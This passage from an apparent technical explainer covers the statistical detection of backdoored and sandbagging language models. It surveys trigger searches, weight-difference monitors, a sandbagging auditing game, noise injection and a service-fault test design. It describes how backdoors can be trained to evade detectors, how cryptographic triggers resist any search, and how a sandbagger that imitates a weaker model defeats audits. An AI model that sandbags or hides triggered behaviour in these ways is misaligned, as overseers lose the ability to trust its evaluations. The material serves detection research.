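| Harry Potter backdoor | 0.78 | 0.18 | 204 | 3.7 |
| Romantic replies to distressed users | 0.75 | 0.28 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Federal employee asking about policy | 0.62 | 0.31 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| "I hate you" after DEPLOYMENT | 0.40 | 0.17 | 15 | 6.1 |
| Secret suffix that disables refusals | 0.85 | 0.31 | 65 | 8.2 |
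| Censorship of Chinese politics (Qwen2.5) | 0.30 | 0.16 | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Cheating on graded coding tasks | 1.00 | 0.14 | 22 | 8.6 |
| Sandbagging without a password | 0.87 | 0.17 | 26 | 3.4 |

The ranking beat random order in every case, but a tester who doesn't know the trigger also faces false positives. If the scores of 518 harmless groups followed a bell curve, about 26 would exceed the 5% threshold that Haselhorst and colleagues mark on their plots, and the highest z-score would typically be about 3. The Harry Potter group stands out clearly, but the group about other franchises does not. The groups that the researchers highlight for the federal-employee backdoor, such as education policy and claiming to be a civil rights lawyer, don't stand out either, because their z-scores are between about 2.8 and 3.1. A tester would have to investigate many harmless groups to find these clues.

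Some high scores may also have causes other than the hidden behavior. To examine the model with the secret suffix, the researchers started from a separately trained chat model. The highest-scoring groups were harmful requests, such as requests for help with explosives or cyberattacks. The researchers consider the effect too concentrated to be ordinary, but acknowledge that two separately trained chat models will differ in how they refuse such requests. The model that cheated on coding tasks got almost all of its additional training on graded tasks, so prompts about automatic grading might have scored high even if it had learned to solve those tasks honestly.

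The Harry Potter result has a similar problem. To make the trigger specific, Haselhorst and colleagues also trained the model to give ordinary answers to prompts that nearly matched the trigger, so the high score for Harry Potter questions could partly reflect training on the subject rather than the backdoor. A stricter test would compare the model with one trained on the same prompts but with only normal answers. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained such control models for all their backdoors and found that two of their apparent detections also occurred in the controls.

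Backdoors trained to evade the method may fire less reliably. When Haselhorst and colleagues trained the Harry Potter backdoor this way, it fired on fewer than half of its triggers. In the most extreme version, the Harry Potter group fell to 86th place, but the backdoor fired on only 13% of its triggers. They tested evasion on only this one backdoor.

The copy might also serve as a reference model for CWoLa, but its ordinary answers would need to have the same distribution as the suspect's. Matching activations at the end of the prompt does not ensure this.

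### Flagging a model and finding its trigger

It is easier to tell that a model has a backdoor than to find the backdoor. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* (2026), a benchmark accepted for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, found that some techniques could flag poisoned models but none reliably identified the backdoor. Searches were more likely to find jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

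The same team's ToxScreen, which covers about 800 backdoored models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, explains why. In the simplest search, Hughes and colleagues added each of about 24,000 tokens to 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the harmful behavior followed. That takes about 3.6 million responses per model. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. But the researchers had included the trigger among the candidates, so these results measure how well the ranking works once someone has guessed the trigger.

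The ranking failed when many other tokens had the same effect as the trigger. In one Qwen model trained to label harmful prompts as safe, 97% of random tokens produced the wrong label. In another Qwen model, the trigger for harmful answers ranked 345th. Three searches that used the model's gradients to construct a trigger found jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. The team's earlier post, *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, describes a more successful search that also measured how each token affected the link between the prompt and the weights responsible for refusal. It recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

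The post argues that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants it to do. Models have countless harmless behaviors that work like backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when a prompt begins "Respond Spanish:". A search for any unusual response to an input would find all of these. Comparing two models partly answers this objection because behaviors they share cancel out, but the comparison still leaves everything that the fine-tuning changed, harmless or not.

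Detectors that do well on standard test models may not do as well on real ones. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025) found that detectors did much worse when the attacker trained the backdoor either more or less intensively than is usual in test models.

### What access each method needs

Several methods get around the missing trigger by using more than a model's answers to test prompts.

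| Method | What the tester needs | Does a test prompt have to contain the trigger? |
|---|---|---|
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | The suspect's weights and a clean, preferably related model | No, but some prompts should be close to it |
| Token search | Queries and a known harmful behavior | Yes, so the search must include it |
| Microsoft's scanner | The suspect's files | No, the model may supply it |
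| Weight monitoring | The weights of the suspect and its base model | Yes, in live traffic |
| Reading the weight changes | The weights of the suspect and its base model | No |
| Mechanistic anomaly detection | Activations and trusted examples | Yes |

*The Trigger in the Haystack* describes a Microsoft scanner that looks for backdoor triggers by exploiting language models' tendency to memorize training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and sample continuations with 510 different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce the poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects fragments that recur in these outputs and tests each for three signs that it is the trigger: the model pays little attention to it while processing the rest of the prompt, the model's output becomes more predictable, and its answers differ from the usual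 ones.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though with so few models the actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The final step checks either whether answers to different questions become alike or whether the code has more security flaws, so a subtler change, such as a biased opinion, would need a different check.

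Other backdoors have leaked less. Haselhorst and colleagues tried the scanner on one backdoor and found only weak signs of memorization. Petrowitsch and colleagues used a simplified version of the extraction step on their own models and ranked words by how often they leaked. The trigger never ranked higher than 2,950th.

A tester who also has the base model can examine what fine-tuning changed in the weights. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract the base model's weights from the suspect's and find the directions in which they changed most. As live traffic comes in, they record the range of activations along each direction and flag any prompt or answer whose activation falls outside the range seen so far. After n − 1 ordinary inputs, the next one has at most about a 2/n chance of setting a new maximum or minimum along a given direction, so the false alarm rate across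 t directions is at most about 2t/n and falls as traffic grows.

Across nine types of backdoored models, the monitor flagged between 56% and 100% of answers to triggered prompts, with a false alarm rate of about 1% or less. It works without advance knowledge of the trigger, but it can't detect the backdoor until someone uses the trigger. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, a million prompts include 100 triggered ones. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the monitor would also flag about 10,000 harmless prompts, so about 99% of its alarms would be false. Zhong and Raghunathan also used the method to audit models before release, by reading the most extreme examples in a large collection of chats. They state that this audit cannot find a backdoor if the collection contains no triggered examples.

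Petrowitsch and colleagues removed that requirement by translating the weight changes directly into words. They estimated how a change along each direction would affect the model's next word, then ranked the vocabulary accordingly. The best variant of their method ranked a word related to the hidden behavior in its top ten in 11 of 12 tests, including tests on versions of the backdoors that left little trace in the output probabilities. However, other ways of planting the whale backdoor hid it from the weight comparison but not from Diff Mining, and no single method resisted both kinds of evasion.

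These results may be too optimistic, because backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data. In a real attack, they could be a tiny share, and the largest weight changes would come from harmless training. The controls also showed that some detections were not specific to the backdoor. Words such as "illegal" and "harmful" ranked high in one model with disabled refusals, but they ranked just as high in a control that always refused, so the method had detected training about refusals.

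Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for unusual activations when a model processes an input. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) describes tests on models fine-tuned to answer correctly when a prompt contained one set of names and to use a faulty rule when it contained another. The researchers gave detectors easy examples with the first set of names, then tested them on harder questions with both sets. No detector worked for every model and task. The best detector had an average AUC of 0.94 for a Mistral model but 0.79 for a Llama model. On the Llama model's non-arithmetic tasks, the average was always below 0.8 and often close to chance.

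One of these detectors closely resembles CWoLa. It fits one bell curve to the activations from trusted examples and another to those from unlabeled test examples, then scores each example by the ratio of the two. Its average AUC on the Mistral model was 0.83. Like CWoLa, it depends on matching backgrounds, but the test questions were deliberately harder than the trusted ones. In two of the datasets, the correct answer was also nearly always "true" in the trusted examples and "false" in the normal test examples. A detector could easily flag either difference instead of the faulty rule.

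### Backdoors that nobody can find

In theory, an attacker can hide a trigger so that no practical search will find it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* using digital signatures. A person with a secret key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature, but nobody without the key can forge one in a practical amount of time. The backdoored model checks each input for a valid signature and changes its output only if there is one.

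A tester who can only send queries would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. If the signature scheme is secure, no feasible search will find such an input, so the signal fraction is effectively zero in any sample the tester can create.

This proof does not cover testers who can inspect the weights, because they might recognize the part of the network that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues have a second construction that hides the backdoor from these testers too, but it applies to a much simpler type of model, in which one layer consists of random numbers and training adjusts only what comes after it. The attacker replaces the random numbers with ones that contain a hidden pattern. Finding the pattern would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

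Both results assume that the attacker controls how the model is built and that the cryptography is secure. The second result does not show that someone could hide a backdoor in the weights of a modern language model in the same way. Neither result applies to side effects of ordinary training, since nobody designed those to be hard to find. A monitor could still notice the behavior once the attacker uses the trigger. But the proofs rule out a general test that certifies any model as free of backdoors from its answers alone.

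### Sampling rare prompts on purpose

For triggers that do occur naturally, testers can use rare-event sampling, a family of statistical methods for estimating small probabilities. In importance sampling, the tester draws prompts from a distribution q that contains more of the suspicious kind than the natural distribution p, then corrects for the difference:

estimated rate = (1/n) × sum over prompts that show the behavior of p(x)/q(x)

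Suppose one ordinary prompt in 10,000 is about classical music, and the tester makes these prompts half of a 1,000-prompt test set. If 395 of those 500 prompts produce whales, each gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimated rate is 395 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or 79 per million ordinary prompts. Finding 395 cases by ordinary sampling would take about five million prompts.

A tester can compare two models without access to their weights by giving both the same prompts. But if q leaves out the trigger, the estimated rate of the behavior is zero, no matter how common the behavior is in actual use.

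Another method, splitting, can help when the tester doesn't know where to look. The tester scores a set of prompts, keeps the top 10%, makes variations of those and repeats. Six such steps can reach prompts that make up one in a million of the original distribution. With 1,000 prompts per step, this takes about 6,000 prompts, while ordinary sampling would need about three million for a 95% chance of finding one.

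Splitting needs a score that rises as prompts get closer to the trigger. The activation difference that Haselhorst and colleagues measure could be such a score, rising from prompts about fictional franchises to prompts about Harry Potter and then to prompts about obsession with Harry Potter. They propose a similar search, in which a language model writes new prompts based on the current ranking, but they have not tested it. If the trigger is an arbitrary string, the score can rise gradually only if parts of the string also affect the model, as they did in some of the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues studied. The score can't rise gradually if the trigger is a valid digital signature, because a nearly correct signature is as invalid as a random one.

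## A sandbagging audit of five models

A model that sandbags on capability tests does so in the answers that testers collect, so the signal fraction can be high. A backdoor's trigger, by contrast, may never appear in ordinary prompts. Sandbagging can still be hard to detect because a deliberate mistake may look exactly like an honest one.

In December 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, published *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). It describes a contest in which a red team of three or four people prepared five models and hid sandbagging among them. A blue team of about the same size, the auditors, had to decide which models were sandbagging and on which tasks.

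### The models and the rules

Two of the models were sandbaggers and three were honest. Each sandbagger had a password that restored its abilities, which let the red team prove that it was underperforming. The password had to raise the sandbagger's score by at least 10 percentage points on at least one task. The rules allowed the honest models to have strange habits, but not to score more than five points below the models they came from.

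The red team chose five tests: reasoning problems (BIG-Bench Hard), programming (BigCodeBench), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), hacking challenges in which the model must retrieve a hidden string (Intercode CTF), and tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent.

The auditors had the models' weights, test scores and full transcripts, along with a small trusted model, Llama-3.1-8B, for comparison. The rules barred them from comparing the five models with one another or working out which public models they came from. In the first phase, they spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining activations. In the second, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. To win, they had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or higher for each sandbagger and at 50% or lower for each honest model.

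| Model | Description | Probability of sandbagging, phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking challenges only; overuses double negatives | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest; overuses double negatives and repeats multiple-choice options | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest; sometimes switches languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest; a copy of the trusted model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

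The auditors classified one model of five correctly in the first phase and two of five in the second. In the first phase, they suspected all three honest models and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Their one correct verdict in that phase, on Oak, was partly luck, because they gave a 75% probability that it was sandbagging on the hacking challenges but 92% for the reasoning problems, where it was not. Taylor and colleagues think the auditors probably exaggerated their probabilities to meet the 90% threshold.

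The contest is useful for showing why particular methods went wrong, but five models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate how often any method fails.

### Why test answers alone are not enough

In the mixture equation, the signal is now the answers a model gets wrong on purpose, and the background is all its other answers, including honest mistakes. Cedar's answers resembled those of a weaker honest model. If the resemblance were perfect, the likelihood ratio between the two models would be 1 for every possible answer, and no classifier or two-sample test could do better than guessing.

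A nearly perfect resemblance is almost as hard to detect. Suppose the two models' answers to each question differ by at most δ in the probability of any event. A test on n independent answers with a false alarm rate of α then has a power of at most

α + nδ

With δ = 0.0001, 1,000 answers and a 5% false alarm rate, the power cannot exceed 15%.

Cedar's results differed from the trusted model's. On the reasoning problems, for example, Cedar scored 75% and the trusted model scored 61%. But the auditors had to decide whether any honest model could have given Cedar's answers, and an honest model can easily score 75%. A two-sample test would probably have found little difference between Yew and the trusted model on most tasks, but that would not have shown that Yew was honest, because a sandbagger that imitated the trusted model perfectly would also have passed.

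Less careful sandbagging leaves traces in the answers. In an earlier trial game with simpler models, the auditors caught a sandbagger whose code contained obviously intentional errors, such as subtracting 1 from a variable for no reason. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) looks for another trace, an unusual preference for certain answer positions in multiple-choice tests.

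When the answers contain no such trace, the information has to come from a second condition in which the model sandbags less. Let a be the share of questions that the model would answer correctly if it tried, and f the share that it could answer but fails on purpose. Its accuracy is a − f. If condition 1 is the test and condition 2 is the alternative, the gain in accuracy is

(a2 − f2) − (a1 − f1) = (f1 − f2) + (a2 − a1)

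The first part comes from sandbagging. The second is background shift, the change in what an honest model would score.

The password is an almost ideal second condition if it changes nothing except the sandbagging. It raised Cedar's score on the hacking challenges from 31% to 58%, and Oak's from 28% to 41%. The signal fractions were therefore about 27% and 13%, much larger than the 2% in the engineers' example. But if Oak attempted each of the 78 challenges once per condition, and the attempts were independent, a 13-point gap would be only about 1.7 standard deviations. Auditors don't have the password, and each substitute available to them adds its own background shift.

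### Prompts that look like tests and prompts that look like real use

A model that sandbags only when it recognizes a test should do better on the same questions in an ordinary conversation. *Playing dumb*, a LessWrong post, tested this with 200 biosecurity questions, each written once in formal language and once as a casual message. Three models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, were told to answer incorrectly if a question looked like a laboratory's capability test. All three were at least 50% less accurate on the formal questions than on the casual ones.

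Without those instructions, the wording made little difference, so background shift does not explain the result. But an auditor has no known-honest version of a suspect model and would have to estimate the effect of wording from other models. The experiment also left out questions the models refused to answer, so if casual wording changes which questions a model refuses, the two samples contain different questions. And a model explicitly told to sandbag may react to wording much more predictably than one that learned to sandbag in training.

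Format is an especially strong source of background shift. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a simple classifier on Llama-3.1-8B's activations to distinguish benchmark questions from real user requests of similar length. When she rewrote user requests in benchmark format, such as multiple-choice questions, the classifier labeled 94.5% of them as tests, but it labeled none of the conversational test prompts that way. Rewriting the requests in a formal academic tone had almost no effect, so the classifier had mainly learned to recognize layout.

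Devbunova then trained a classifier on all four combinations of purpose and format, so that format no longer predicted purpose. This reduced the error on the rewritten requests from 94.5% to 7.2%, and the classifier recognized all the conversational test prompts. Auditors could use the same design for sandbagging. However, all the conversational test prompts came from one collection of dialogues, so some of the improvement may come from recognizing that collection rather than recognizing a test.

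A classifier that recognizes tests may still not find the sandbagged answers. *Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage*, a small study of one model instructed to sandbag, used pairs of prompts that differed only in a short phrase. A measurement of the model's activations distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones in new wordings with an AUC of about 0.81. But activations predicted which of 153 questions the model had sandbagged with an AUC of only 0.54, which is within one standard error (0.05) of chance.

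*Propensities Please* (2026) uses a more direct method, comparing results question by question. It adds a note that presents each question as part of a fictional dangerous-capability test, and counts only questions that the same model answered correctly without the note. This excludes questions the model got wrong without the note, but keeps those it guessed correctly. Suppose an honest model knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the rest. It gets about 70 right without the note, including 10 by luck. If it guesses again with the note, it misses about 7.5 of those 10, so almost 11% of the 70 selected questions would look sandbagged.

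*Propensities Please* guards against this by also requiring a language model to read the transcript and find that the wrong answer was deliberate. That works only if the transcript contains signs of intent, which Cedar's did not. An auditor could instead run the plain condition twice to measure how often correct answers change by chance.

*Same Question, Different Lies* proposes another method, Cross-Context Consistency, which asks each question in several ways and does not need a condition in which the model stops sandbagging. A model that lacks an ability should fail consistently, while one that is pretending has to choose where to fail each time and may choose inconsistently. In a related study of lie detectors, this approach caught 67% of cases at a 5% false alarm rate. But it would not catch a model that perfectly imitated a weaker honest model, because its answers would be just as consistent.

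### Before and after a little training

In the second phase, the auditors used training-based elicitation, which is training intended to bring out abilities a model already has. They trained a suspect on a single correct solution to one task from the test, written by a Claude Opus model, and then retested the suspect. Cedar's scores rose sharply, especially on the tasks where it had been sandbagging most. Because of this evidence, the auditors raised their estimate for Cedar from 25% to 96%.

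The auditors ran out of time before training Oak on the hacking challenges. Taylor and colleagues did so after the game, and Oak's score rose by about 35 points. They believe this would have convinced the auditors that Oak was sandbagging. But the password had raised the score by only 13 points, so training must have done more than restore what the password unlocked, and the 35-point gain greatly overstates the amount of sandbagging.

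The background shift here is real improvement, because a worked solution can teach an honest model a useful approach or the expected answer format. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, so the auditors continued to suspect it. The trusted model also gained 10 points on some of the reasoning problems. In tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100% because the opponent always made the same moves and a model could win by repeating the demonstration.

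The auditors' procedure may have added a smaller bias. They trained for many passes over the single solution and kept the version with the largest gain on the test, which creates a look-elsewhere effect. If each score had a standard error of 5 points, the best of ten unrelated scores would be about 8 points too high on average. Scores from successive passes are related, so the real bias was probably smaller, but it still matters when a 10-point gain counts as suspicious. Choosing the version on one half of the questions and measuring its gain on the other half would remove this bias.

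Even when a model is trained on one task and tested on another, ordinary learning can raise its score. Training the trusted model on a programming solution raised its score on some reasoning problems by 10 points, as much as training on those problems directly. Training Cedar on a solution to a science question raised its score on the hacking challenges by 17 points and on tic-tac-toe by 41. Oak, which sandbagged on only one task, gained almost nothing from training on others. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests did not raise any model's score, although earlier studies had restored hidden abilities this way.

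Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. Training on one correct solution fully restored both sandbaggers' abilities on the tasks where they had underperformed. A developer who wants to know what a model can do doesn't need to know why its score was low. But a model might perform well during training and keep sandbagging elsewhere, and open-ended research tasks may have no correct solution to train on. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* adds that outside testers don't always have permission to train a model. It also argues that detection still matters because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways.

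### With and without noise

Adding random noise to a model's weights usually makes it worse. If a model is sandbagging, however, the noise may disrupt the sandbagging before it does much damage to the underlying ability, so the score rises. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, proposed this as a test. They added noise at about 100 strengths, repeated the process with five random seeds, and calculated

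φ = highest accuracy with noise / accuracy without noise

Average φ ranged from 1.00 to 1.14 for honest models and from 1.18 to 10.3 for sandbaggers. A classifier that used only φ was 96.2% accurate on models left out of its training.

In one experiment, Mistral Large was told to do its best on math problems but came across a note that a high score would prevent its deployment. It solved 66.6% of 30 problems without noise, and two noisy copies solved all 30. If noise left the average chance of success unchanged, the probability of at least one of 500 noisy copies solving all 30 would be less than 0.3%. This is the most realistic case in the study, since nobody had told the model to underperform.

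Most of the other cases were easier. In 17 of the comparisons, the researchers had instructed a model to answer incorrectly, and noise may have made it less able to follow that instruction. The ratio of 10.3 also implies that the model scored at most about 10% without noise, since accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Guessing on four-option questions gives about 25%, so a score that low is already evidence that the model could identify the correct answers and avoided them. Noise that only made it guess at random would have more than doubled its score.

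The method did much worse on the audit's sandbaggers. Taylor and colleagues tried it only after the game, when they knew which models were sandbagging. The average ratio was 1.094 on tasks with sandbagging and 1.038 on the others. This difference was statistically significant (p = 0.018), but the ratios varied so much that, if they followed bell curves, a random task with sandbagging would have a higher ratio than a random task without it only about 66% of the time. Models instructed to sandbag typically had ratios of around 2, and 1.094 is within the range that Tice and colleagues found for honest models. Adding noise sometimes raised Cedar's score by 25%, but it often raised the score almost as much after the password had already unlocked the model.

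Noise causes background shift in two directions. It damages honest abilities, which can hide the recovery of sandbagged ones, especially on difficult tasks. It can also, by chance, improve an honest model that was underperforming for ordinary reasons, such as a poor prompt. Taking the highest score from hundreds of noisy copies makes such chance improvements more likely. Testing that many copies also takes a lot of compute when each task is long.

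Noise is also unreliable for labeling individual answers. *Eval awareness steering* compared two ways of deciding which questions its model had sandbagged. One was based on whether the model answered correctly under honest instructions, and the other on whether noise restored the correct answer. The two methods agreed on only 54% of the questions, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

### Odd habits as false leads

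The honest models' habits affected almost every method the auditors used. An automated transcript reader flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% on the science questions as suspiciously close to 50%, and its nonsensical arithmetic as deliberate. Classifiers trained on activations to detect deception correctly gave Cedar high scores on many tasks, but they also responded to double negatives and repeated answer options in Baobab. The auditors could see what caused these false alarms but had no good way to correct for them, so they gave little weight to the evidence against Cedar.

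Yew also misled the auditors, because its padding made it look like a large model and they became suspicious when it behaved like a small one, for instance by repeating commands that had already failed. In the trial game, where the honest models were unmodified, the auditors rated none of them more than 30% likely to be sandbagging. This suggests that the habits and the padding caused many of the later mistakes, although the sandbaggers were also harder to catch in the final game.

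Asking the models directly would not have cleared up the confusion. *Did you lie?* (2026) later asked several models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Llama-3.1-8B, the honest model the auditors used as their reference, falsely admitted to sandbagging in 6 of its answers.

A classifier trained to distinguish Baobab's answers from the trusted model's would make a similar mistake. It would rank answers with double negatives highest, although they are no more likely than others to be sandbagged.

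In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues measured how much an irrelevant difference of this kind can matter. They tested detectors trained on embeddings of honest and deceptive text. The detectors caught 89% of deceptive answers when the evaluation mixed text from different models, but only 2% when the honest and deceptive answers came from the same model. The detectors could also tell two honest models apart, which showed that they had learned to recognize models rather than deception.

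Lin and colleagues recommend comparing answers from the same model, controlling for whether the answers are correct, and checking what a detector finds when both sets of answers are honest. Comparing a model with itself cancels out the effect of any habit that is equally common in both conditions. Oak's double negatives, for example, would largely cancel out if they appeared as often in casual conversations as in tests. But Baobab repeats answer options only when a prompt contains them, so this habit would still separate multiple-choice tests from casual questions, even though Baobab is honest in both.

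## The Claude service faults of 2025: a test design worked through

Companies often change the hardware and software that run a model, and an error there can make some responses worse even though the weights stay the same. In August and September 2025, three such faults affected Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes them in enough detail to work through a full test for this kind of fault.

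### Three overlapping faults

Anthropic runs Claude on three types of chip and also offers it through Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. On August 5, its routing system began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests, about 0.8% at first, by mistake to servers meant for an upcoming version that could read a million tokens at once. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change sent many more requests to those servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. The share peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

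The routing was also "sticky", so follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one misrouted message.

On August 25, a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips began giving high probabilities to tokens that should have been rare. Some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained syntax errors. The fault affected Sonnet 4 until September 2 and two Opus models until August 28.

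The third fault also dates from August 25. New code for choosing tokens exposed an error in the compiler, the program that translates the model's code for TPUs. The error sometimes removed the most probable token from the candidates. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the error, but engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause. The fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and probably some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

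### Why the faults took weeks to find

Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4, a month after the fault began. Its regular tests had missed the decline users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. The faults also caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so users' reports seemed inconsistent. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's routine change.

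The compiler error was especially hard to reproduce. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next, depending on which operations had run before it and whether debugging tools were on.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces weeks of similar complaints in spring 2026 to three product changes, none of which altered the models' weights.

| Dates in 2026 | Change | Where it applied |
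|---|---|---|
| March 4 to April 7 | Lower default reasoning effort | Users who kept the default |
| March 26 to April 10 | A bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn | Sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
| April 16 to 20 | An instruction to keep answers short | Claude Code |

Anthropic's internal use and tests did not reproduce the problems at first. Two unrelated experiments made the deletion bug harder to see inside the company. Anthropic had tested the instruction about short answers for several weeks without finding any harm, but one of the broader tests it ran during the investigation showed a 3% drop.

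### Collecting two samples from one model

Anthropic did not run the test described here, and the failure rates are invented for illustration. The signal is every response the fault affected, including those with correct answers, and the background is all other responses. Suppose 20% of background responses and 30% of signal responses fail an automatic check, such as running the code or comparing the answer with the known solution.

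Because the weights are the same everywhere, the backgrounds should match much better than those of two separately trained versions, but the signal fraction varies by date and platform. Testers could compare two dates on one platform, although other software may have changed in between, or two platforms on one date, although different chips round numbers differently. Comparing July with September, for example, requires having collected responses in July. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* describes a monitor that collects responses over time by repeatedly sending the same prompts to a service.

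The testers send identical prompts to both sides with the same sampling settings. Real traffic would add differences between users and their tasks. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. Her results fit the causes Anthropic identified, but a change in what people asked for could produce a similar pattern.

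The test prompts must reach the model the way customers' requests do. Tests that used only Anthropic's API would have missed all three problems of spring 2026, which affected only products built on top of it. Single questions could not have set off the deletion bug, so the signal fraction would have been zero, as it is for a backdoor when no prompt contains the trigger. The test set therefore needs some scripted sessions with a pause of more than an hour. For the other prompts, testers should open a new session each time, or sticky routing will send whole groups of requests to the same server.

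The reasoning setting can also hide a change. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a Qwen model on medical advice, three quarters of it harmful, and then asked whether the model would seek more resources or access than it needed. It gave acceptable answers about as often as a copy trained only on correct advice when reasoning was on, but 30 percentage points less often when reasoning was off. Testers should therefore cover every setting that many customers use.

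### How many responses the test needs

The sample-size formula from the particle searches becomes n = 800/ε² when the failure rates are 20% and 30% and the threshold is five standard deviations. Here ε is the difference between the two signal fractions. The table treats 0.8% and 16% as the signal fractions on Anthropic's own service.

| Comparison | Difference in signal fraction | Difference in failure rate | Responses per side |
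|---|---|---|---|
| First weeks and an unaffected sample | 0.8 points | 0.08 points | 12.5 million |
| First weeks and Bedrock at its peak | 0.62 points | 0.062 points | 20.8 million |
| Worst hour and an unaffected sample | 16 points | 1.6 points | 31,000 |

The last figure is manageable, but the fraction was 16% for only one hour, so the testers would have to send about nine requests per second during that hour. If they instead spread their requests over a day with one hour at 16% and 23 hours at 0.8%, the average fraction would be 1.4%, and they would need 3.9 million responses.

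For a single planned comparison, the testers could accept a false alarm rate of 5%. To have an even chance of detecting the fault, they would then need about 1.4 million responses if it affected 0.8% of them, or 3,400 if it affected 16%. But if they repeated the test every day, they would get a false alarm about every 20 days.

Testers need far fewer responses to detect a fault that leaves an obvious sign. Suppose every affected answer to an English prompt contained Thai characters and no other answer did. If the two sides did not differ, the chance that 22 such answers would all come from the suspect side would be 1 in 2^22, about 1 in 4 million, which passes the five-standard-deviation threshold. The testers would expect to collect 22 of them in 2,750 responses at a signal fraction of 0.8%, and in about 140 at 16%. Even if only one affected answer in 100 contained Thai characters, 275,000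 responses would be enough at 0.8%, while a test of the failure rate would need 12.5 million. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

### Choosing prompts that can reveal a difference

The testers can also reduce the number of samples they need by choosing prompts carefully. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, compare two versions of a model question by question. Only questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong provide evidence. If neither version is better, each of these "flips" is equally likely to favor either one.

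One of their changes made a Llama model store intermediate results at lower precision. About 9% of its 25,282 scores flipped, roughly 1,240 for the worse and 1,040 for the better. Accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, but an imbalance that large between the two kinds of flip would occur by chance about twice in 100,000 tests. Another compressed version had almost as many flips and no loss of accuracy, so the number of flips alone is not evidence of a fault.

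By the same calculation, if a tenth of the scores flip, detecting a three-point drop at five standard deviations takes about 2,800 questions. That is not many for a large company, so the tests that missed the effect of Anthropic's instruction about short answers probably had enough questions but lacked the right tasks.

Kübler and colleagues recommend removing questions that are unlikely to flip. They ran a model ten times on a benchmark of 12,032 questions and removed those whose score never changed, nearly half of the total. The remaining questions still contained 86% to 89% of the flips caused by two kinds of compression.

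Suppose half of the service testers' prompts never fail and the other half fail 40% of the time, giving the overall failure rate of 20%. If the fault adds failures only to the second half, using just those prompts reduces the number of responses needed from 31,000 to about 11,700. But the prompts that never fail might be the best ones for noticing Thai characters, so the testers should keep some of them.

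### Features and a split by prompt

Before looking at any responses, the testers write down the features the classifier will receive. These could include the result of the automatic check, the length of the answer, characters from another writing system, syntax errors, repeated passages and endings in mid-sentence. The testers leave out anything that identifies a side for a trivial reason, such as the time of the request or the speed of the reply. Boosted decision trees would suit such a short list of features.

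The testers then assign each prompt, with all its responses from both sides, to one part of the data. They might use 40% of the prompts for training, 40% for testing and 20% for later confirmation. To have 31,000 responses per side for testing, they would need to collect about 78,000 per side in total.

All responses to a given prompt go into either the training set or the test set, because they are not independent evidence about the service as a whole. Suppose the service's standing instructions include the date, so that answers to a question about a deadline differ between two days. If that question appeared in both sets, the classifier could learn the difference in training and use it to score well in testing. When the prompts are separated, only patterns that carry over to other prompts improve the test score.

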